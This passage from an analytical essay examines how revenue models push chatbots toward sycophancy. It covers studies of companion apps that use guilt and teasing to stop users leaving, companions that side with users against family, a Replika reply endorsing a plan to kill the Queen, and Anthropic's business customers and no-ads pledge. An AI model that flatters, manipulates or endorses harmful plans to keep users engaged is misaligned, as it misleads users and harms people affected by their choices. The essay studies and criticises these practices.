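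All three versions increased both conversation length and retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. A company that chose among them by conversation length would have released the version that kept the fewest users. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern in earlier data from Zo, a social chatbot that Microsoft ran before the current generation. The people with the longest conversations came back for fewer of them, although this is only a correlation.

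Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether Chai's method also taught its chatbot to take the user's side, but it could have. If Ruth asks for a different reply each time her companion suggests that she should have called Daniel, the scoring model will learn to avoid the suggestion. But people also ask for a different reply when the first is dull or makes no sense, which must have happened often with a model as weak as GPT-J. Filtering out these bad replies could explain much of the gain. In a separate test, a scoring model that looked for replies worth four stars, the top rating, barely lengthened conversations, while one that only avoided replies worth one or two stars lengthened them by nearly 10%.

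The paper is dated, because any current model would write better replies than GPT-J. No companion company seems to have published a comparable test since, so outsiders have to infer what these apps do now by talking to them or to their users.

### What a companion says to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the company a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps used that chance. On each app, GPT-4o played the user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye.

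Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or hinting that there was more to tell. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics.

These rates don't closely match revenue models. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads at the time, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates, while Chai had the lowest apart from Flourish. Chai had also published a method for training on engagement. Flourish's clean record fits the idea that commercial pressure matters, but it is only one app, and a wellness app probably wouldn't pressure users to stay anyway.

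De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes. When they said goodbye, the companion gave one of six replies, and they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
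|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

People sent nearly 16 times as many messages after the teasing reply as after the plain one (the paper's summary gives 14 times as the largest effect), and they kept chatting for another 82 seconds. They stayed because they were curious, and some who got the more forceful replies stayed to object. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

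It is doubtful that longer use benefits a company charging a flat subscription, though De Freitas and colleagues argue that subscriptions, ads and in-app purchases all benefit from it. If a message costs a cent to answer, as in the earlier example, the teasing reply costs the company about 3 cents per goodbye and earns nothing from a subscriber who sees no ads. The grab, the plea and the complaint look even worse for the company, since people who read them said they would be more likely to quit. The teasing reply and "You're leaving already?" did not clearly have that effect. The teasing reply is the main worry because it kept people more than twice as long as "You're leaving already?" did.

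The tactic also worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to depend on attachment. It doesn't involve agreement either, since a companion can keep Ruth from leaving with an unfinished sentence without expressing any view about the car.

### Taking the user's side

Companion chatbots take sides, and some users value them for it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats.

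A 20-year-old who uses the app Maoxiang said that when she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would tell her "you're right and your boyfriend's wrong". She said this felt good, and she turned to the companion more often because she could count on it to agree. Another woman told her companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often.

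When another user complained that his family didn't understand his autism, his companion claimed to have had the same trouble with its own family. He said that being able to relate to each other helped his mental health, and that "the $40 is worth it".

This is some of the best evidence that agreeing with each user's moral views can earn money, because it comes from users of the products, one of whom names a sum. But there are only a handful of them, and the researchers found several through their public posts about AI relationships. The study also didn't test whether users would have paid as much for a companion that sometimes took the boyfriend's side.

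The boyfriend might have a companion too. It would probably tell him he was right, but no one seems to have run that test on a companion app.

There is little evidence on how companions respond to plainly wrong conduct. The best-known case dates from 2021, when a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A London court later heard that he had told his Replika companion that this was his purpose, and that it had replied that this was "very wise". A single exchange with a weak model can't show how often companions endorsed such plans then, let alone now. Cheng and colleagues' large comparison of how often chatbots endorse harmful acts covered general models, not companion apps.

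### Does attachment need agreement?

Companions in Chen and Hiniker's study were often disagreeable. The companion that sided with the woman against her boyfriend was also jealous. It kept asking whether she really loved it, and while role-playing as her professor, it accused her over a male student in the next seat. She was still in the relationship after more than a year.

So a companion can quarrel with its user and still side with her against everyone else. Jealousy gives a character a reason to do both, since the boyfriend is a rival. When one participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said that they might not understand what the concert meant to her, but promised that it always would. A companion that tells Ruth she was right about the car flatters her, as an assistant would, but it may also leave her with one fewer person to talk to.

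A company that sells messages can earn more from an argument between the companion and the user than from an hour of agreement. One participant said that her companion would angrily block her after an argument, and that winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to buy more. Chen and Hiniker don't show that anyone designed the arguments to sell messages.

There are limits to what users will accept. Another woman picked a character from a book she hadn't read because he seemed like a gentleman. He turned out to be possessive, called her an idiot and told her what to wear. When she tried to leave, he threatened to kill himself. She ended the relationship and is now afraid to try another, so the company presumably lost a customer.

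Some people must enjoy characters who argue, such as villains, but enjoying drama doesn't show that users want a companion to tell them they have wronged someone. In the closest experiment, by Hall and Hart, people discussing relationship problems preferred a validating chatbot to a challenging one. Participants had only one conversation, with a chatbot they hadn't used before. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might take criticism from it better, as people do from old friends.

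Chatbots can also be clingy when the company behind them doesn't sell companionship. Six of the 16 participants had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI earns nothing extra from that reply under a flat subscription. The model may just have been imitating the insecure girlfriends in the novels and films it learned from.

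### Two subscriptions at the same price

If an assistant and a companion each cost Ruth $20 a month, both companies would have the same formal incentive to get her to renew. But what she would lose by hearing an unwelcome answer from the companion differs from what she would lose by hearing one from the assistant.

Suppose the assistant and the companion are each worth $30 a month to her. Of the assistant's value, $27 comes from help with her work and $3 from talking about her family. For the companion, the amounts are reversed. Now suppose candid answers about Daniel halve the value of the personal conversations.

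| | Value when it takes her side | Value when it is candid | Does she renew at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $30 | $28.50 | Yes |
| Companion | $30 | $16.50 | No |

The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the companion's value halves. If it fell by only a quarter, the companion would still be worth $23.25 to her, and she would keep it. But candor is a much greater risk for a company that sells companionship.

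Attachment can also weaken a company's incentive to flatter. Someone who has grown fond of a companion over two years won't leave because of one awkward conversation, particularly if she would lose everything it has stored about her mother. The company therefore risks least by being honest with its most attached users, who may need honesty most. It has the strongest reason to flatter new users, who could easily leave. Since De Freitas and colleagues describe these apps as having high long-run churn, companies will always have plenty of new users to win over.

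Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested another reason for restraint in a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana (2025). He accepted that companies have an indirect incentive to make chatbots sycophantic if users like it, but said that what people like in small doses can add up to behavior they dislike. In the same article, Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan called agreeability a "psychological hook" and the opposite of good care. Both could be right if agreeability keeps users engaged for a few months and then begins to annoy them.

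### What regulators have asked about engagement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. But it requested internal evidence that outsiders lack, such as how the companies test and monitor their characters.

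California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, deals mostly with safety. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might otherwise think it is human, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

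None of these measures would stop a companion from siding with its user. A companion can tell a user they are right in one sentence, so a break after three hours comes too late to prevent it. Reminding users that the companion is artificial may not help either, because such labels made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

China's rules go further on engagement. Its interim measures on humanlike AI services forbid companies from inducing addiction or offering minors virtual intimate relationships, according to the Huxiu article. The addiction rule could in principle cover the teasing goodbye, though a regulator would have to decide when charming a user becomes inducing addiction.

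Several American families sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026. In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its data, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). They counted 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors. The company has since said that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer.

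In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent a letter about sycophancy to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI, Chai and Replika. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state laws, and asked for safety tests, independent audits and clear warnings to users. They also asked the companies to keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to raise revenue.

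That last request addresses the link between a company's revenue and its chatbot's answers more directly than the California law does. OpenAI could partly meet it by letting a team that isn't responsible for growth hold back a model. Replika would find this harder, because how warmly a companion takes its user's side is both a safety question and a large part of what the user pays for. It may be impossible to make the safety decision separately from the commercial one.

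## Business customers and Anthropic's promise to carry no advertising

People who pay for a companion chatbot are buying their own conversations, but when a company buys a chatbot for its staff, the manager who signs the contract may never talk to it. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra, and very few of them could have had a say in the purchase.

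Anthropic relies on business customers more than its main rivals do, and it has promised to keep ads out of Claude. If selling to organizations gives a company less reason to side with each user, the effect should be easiest to find at Anthropic.

### What a wrong "yes" costs the buyer

Suppose Ruth buys materials for a building firm. She asks Claude to confirm that her favorite supplier has made the best of three offers, and it agrees without noticing a delivery charge. Ruth is pleased, but the firm overpays by $40,000. The firm that loses the money also decides whether to keep paying for Claude. Daniel, by contrast, has no say in whether Ruth renews her own subscription, though he bears the consequences when a chatbot takes her side about the car.

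Businesses can also check the results of many tasks, such as whether code runs or an invoice matches the order. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists fabricated outputs among the risks, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Customers who find such errors can switch models, because many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's and move work between them as new versions come out.

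Business customers can leave Anthropic more easily than the word "contract" suggests. In June 2026 the data firm PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic's revenue highly, contrasting it with that of consumer AI companies, where retention is "behavioral rather than contractual". But Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without any long-term commitment. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra. That is less than the $17 billion Anthropic had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic therefore has to keep its business customers satisfied month by month, much as OpenAI does with its subscribers.

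Buyers' checks are far from perfect. Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with agents that work on their own, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. As agents take on more work, wrongly agreeing with a user could cost the buyer more and be harder to notice.

### Employees who run up the bill

Managers decide whether to renew, but under metered pricing the daily bill depends on how much employees use the product. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, two commentators discuss companies whose bills rose from almost nothing to $10 million because of what individual developers were doing.

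Anthropic's *net revenue retention* was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. PitchBook had estimated 140% to 170%. Spending grows this much mostly because customers give Claude more work. Employees who enjoy using Claude will probably give it more, and some may enjoy being agreed with.

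Metered pricing can directly reward an AI company when its model wrongly agrees with a user. Suppose a developer asks an agent to build something from a flawed plan, and the agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 to do it. At the prices of Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, that costs $12. Pointing out the flaw first would add about a cent to the bill, but if the agent praises the plan, builds it and then has to build it again, Anthropic takes in $24.

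The extra $12 isn't worth it for Anthropic if the customer notices. If the customer spends $100,000 a year, the mistake wipes out the gain by raising the chance of losing a year's business by only about one in 8,000. The developer's wasted day probably cost the customer far more than the tokens did.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it thinks buyers care about the cost of finished work. It highlights in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. It also estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. A company trying to earn as much as possible from each task would not make tasks cheaper unless it expected customers to run many more of them.

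One of Morningstar's commentators, Rolfes, thinks Anthropic should charge by the task instead. Redoing the developer's work would then cost Anthropic money, so the company would have more reason to correct a bad plan at the start. But it would also have a reason to call a task finished too early.

### Products that other companies build on Claude

Some businesses buy access to Claude to build products for their own customers, and they may want it to agree with those customers. A developer selling a companion app has the same reason to please its users whether it trains its own model or rents one. If it rents Claude, Anthropic earns money on every message. Anthropic could then receive income that depends on flattery without selling companionship itself.

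A shop that uses a chatbot to handle complaints would like angry customers to feel understood, but it doesn't want the chatbot to agree that they deserve refunds, particularly if the agreement might be legally binding. It would probably instruct the chatbot to sympathize with everyone without conceding anything. Customers on opposite sides of a dispute would get equally warm replies, but the chatbot wouldn't tell either of them that they were right.

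Anthropic can forbid some uses, but enforcing its rules against paying customers can cost it billions of dollars. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Sacra's account of the same estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, so many of these cases may have had nothing to do with how a chatbot treated people. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts another company between Anthropic and the end user.

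### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced on February 4, 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads (Slashdot, *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*, 2026). ChatGPT showed its first ads five days later. Anthropic also promoted its promise with Super Bowl ads, which are among the most expensive available.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and that the answers won't include product placements users didn't ask for. Anthropic explains that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, and that people reveal more in them than in a search.

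Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other possible causes, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. This argument is about recommendations and has little bearing on whether an assistant sides with the user in a quarrel.

The argument about engagement is more relevant. Anthropic writes that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It says that more time or more visits don't necessarily mean Claude is more helpful, because the most useful conversation may be short or may settle the matter without a follow-up.

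OpenAI's Nick Turley made nearly the same point about short conversations when ChatGPT had no ads. Anthropic also criticizes a second measure, how often people return, which OpenAI treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI promised in January not to optimize for time spent, but Anthropic's statement contains no promise about how it will use either measure when it trains or chooses its models.

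Anthropic also admits that it doesn't fully understand how the goals it sets for a model turn into specific behavior, so a system built around ads could have unpredictable results. This is a good reason to be cautious about ads, and equally about a system built around keeping subscribers.

The claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too optimistic. Anthropic gains when subscribers renew and when they upgrade from the $20 plan to the $100 one. One paying customer complained on Slashdot of constant pop-ups about usage limits and upgrades. Those pop-ups are attempts to sell something, though they aren't third-party ads.

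### How much the promise costs

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic has given up very little, because Claude has few consumer users to show ads to. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, calls Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

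Anthropic's income comes mostly from large customers, however one divides it.

| Way of dividing the income | Larger part | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| By method of payment, January–September 2026 | Metered use, $26.3 billion (79%) | Subscriptions, including business seats, $6.9 billion (21%) |
| By size of customer, 12 months to September 2026 | About 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 each, $26.1 billion (74%) | About 40 million smaller customers (26%) |
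| By type of customer, PitchBook's figure from June 2026 | Businesses, 80% | Everyone else, 20% |

These rows don't separate developers from other businesses. The smaller customers paid an average of about $230 over the year, or $19 a month, which is close to the price of one Pro subscription. The large customers paid an average of about $2.2 million over the year.

If Claude made as much from ads as ChatGPT does, adjusted for each chatbot's share of American internet users, it would make roughly $440 million a year, compared with ChatGPT's $3 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its promise to carry no advertising would cost it about half of 1% of that. This estimate ignores users outside the United States and the higher prices that advertisers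 might pay to reach Claude's professional audience, but either would have to add a great deal of ad revenue to make the cost a substantial share of Anthropic's revenue.

The promise is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it had ChatGPT's audience and costs. But giving up little revenue also makes the promise easier to keep, and users benefit from the absence of ads whether or not the company sacrificed anything. The revenue Anthropic gives up may also grow. If OpenAI reached its target of $100 billion in advertising revenue in 2030 and Claude's audience stayed the same size relative to ChatGPT's, the equivalent figure for Anthropic would be nearly $15 billion.

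### Whether the promise binds

Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit its decision to carry no advertising, it will be open about its reasons, and that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of its concerns. Several commenters on Slashdot expected the promise to fail, and some compared it to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". One argued that the company hadn't promised anything, only described what it wanted Claude to be. That is unfair, because Anthropic plainly stated that Claude will remain ad-free, though it didn't say for how long.

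Anthropic's spending could make the promise harder to keep. It has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months after September. But the $440 million from ads at ChatGPT's current rates would cover only a little over two days of those payments. Anthropic would do better to find a few hundred more large customers.

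Anthropic's legal form gives users limited protection. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct". A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally choose most of the company's directors.

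Those affected would in principle include Daniel, who suffers if Claude encourages Ruth to keep the car and stop calling him. A duty of loyalty to the user would leave him out. But a duty to balance interests gives directors wide discretion, so they could defend either keeping the promise to carry no advertising or dropping it to fund free access.

Employees may be a stronger check. Many joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, and the company warns investors that staff might leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. Showing ads could make them feel that way, especially after Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign against ads.

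Anthropic could also earn money from shopping without carrying ads. It plans to let Claude handle purchases and bookings, and says the user should start any such transaction. Its statement doesn't rule out charging the seller a fee, as Meta plans to do when Muse helps complete a sale. The statement also leaves open whether other companies may show ads in products they build on Claude.

### People who can't pay, and people who do

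The former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig accepts that ads can fund wider access, so a chatbot without them may mainly serve those who can pay. Anthropic replies that it still offers a free version and keeps improving the smaller models behind it. It gives nonprofits large discounts, has brought tools and training to teachers in more than 60 countries, and may introduce cheaper plans.

Anthropic's business customers already help to pay for free users, which resembles Hitzig's proposal for a surcharge on companies. But a surcharge would be a lasting obligation, while Anthropic can reduce its free allowance whenever computing capacity is scarce. OpenAI's $8 plan with ads also gives an option to people who need more than a free allowance but can't afford $20. How much these people lose from Anthropic's decision not to carry ads depends on whether ads make the advice worse, which nobody has measured.

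Paying subscribers raise a different problem, because Anthropic still wants them to renew. They account for a minority of its $81 billion in annual revenue, but if that share were a fifth, they would bring in about $16 billion a year, roughly five times as much as ChatGPT's ads do. As in the earlier worked example, a small fall in cancellations could be enough to make agreeing with users profitable.

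The best reply is that many of these subscribers pay mainly for help with their work, as Ruth did in the comparison of an assistant with a companion. Anthropic began merging its chat app with its agent for office work in September 2026, so people can now ask a personal question and delegate a long task in the same conversation. Someone who relies on Claude for her monthly accounts is unlikely to cancel because Claude suggested calling her brother. Candor therefore risks little revenue, but Anthropic would still gain if flattery kept even a few wavering subscribers.

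### Is Claude less agreeable?

The independent evidence doesn't show that selling to businesses has a clear effect. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of older models, Claude endorsed advice seekers about as often as Google's Gemini did.

Even if current versions of Claude are much less sycophantic than their rivals, business customers may not be the reason. Anthropic's researchers tested for sycophancy in 2022, before the company had any customers. Its first commercial sales brought in $41 million in 2023, according to Rijo.

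Customers may still have helped to keep that work going. Nolan reported in December 2025 that businesses, and software engineers in particular, favored Anthropic for its coding tools and its reputation for safety. In its filing, Anthropic also presents Claude's written rules on safety and honesty as a reason to choose it. But Anthropic is promoting its own product there, and a buyer who asks for a safe model may mean one that won't leak data or delete files. Probably few business customers have tested whether Claude gives both sides of a dispute the same answer.

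Training for business work could indirectly affect personal advice. If Anthropic trains a model to object to bad code and faulty contracts, the model might also challenge what users say about family quarrels. But Ruth's account of her brother Daniel may not contain evidence of its own faults, as a contract does, so a model could become very good at spotting errors in documents and still accept whatever she says about him.

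Researchers could test whether candor about work carries over to moral questions by giving successive versions of Claude two sets of questions. One set would contain flawed work, such as faulty code, and the other would describe quarrels from each side with the same facts. If newer versions were less likely both to approve flawed work and to side with whoever was asking, the candor would appear to carry over. If Claude became stricter about code but still told both people in a quarrel that they were right, the candor business customers were getting would not extend to moral questions.

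### Moral questions on an employer's account

Anthropic earns very little when Ruth complains about Daniel on her employer's account. At the earlier price of $0.007 for a short exchange with one of the cheaper models, 40 exchanges bring in 28 cents, though the charge rises if the model rereads a long conversation each time. The flawed coding plan brought in an extra $12. Business income therefore gives Anthropic hardly any direct reason to prolong moral conversations or make them pleasant.

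It gives the company hardly any reason to make them honest, either. The moral answer an employer wants depends on who is involved in the dispute. In Ruth's case, the employer doesn't care who gets the car and would probably be happiest if she went back to work. The preferences in this table are inferred from the buyer's interests, not from a survey.

| Dispute | What the organization paying for the chatbot would probably want |
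|---|---|
| Ruth and her brother | No particular answer, and a short conversation |
| Ruth and a colleague | The same answer to both, or no verdict |
| Ruth and her employer | The company's policy, or a referral to the personnel department |
| A customer and the company | Sympathy, with no admission of fault |

The dispute between colleagues is unusual because one customer, their employer, pays for both people's use of Claude. Suppose Ruth and a colleague each believe the other took credit for a project. If Claude tells both that they have been wronged, the employer gets two angrier employees and perhaps two formal complaints. A family that shares a subscription might have a similar interest in avoiding this, but Ruth and Daniel have separate accounts, so no customer loses when Claude gives them conflicting answers.

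Even this employer might prefer a chatbot that gives no verdict to one that gives a fair verdict. If Claude concluded that Ruth's colleague had behaved badly, she could attach the answer to her complaint, and the company would have to explain why its own software had agreed with her. The company would be safer with a chatbot that listed the facts each employee should establish and referred them both to a manager. That chatbot would also avoid agreeing with each user, but neither employee would learn what they had done wrong.

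When the employer's own conduct is in question, it may actively want the chatbot to agree. A lender might ask Claude to write a letter that frightens late payers without quite lying to them. Calling the letter firm but fair helps the lender collect, while objecting slows it down. Like Daniel, the people who receive the letter suffer the consequences of the chatbot's answer but neither choose nor pay for the chatbot.
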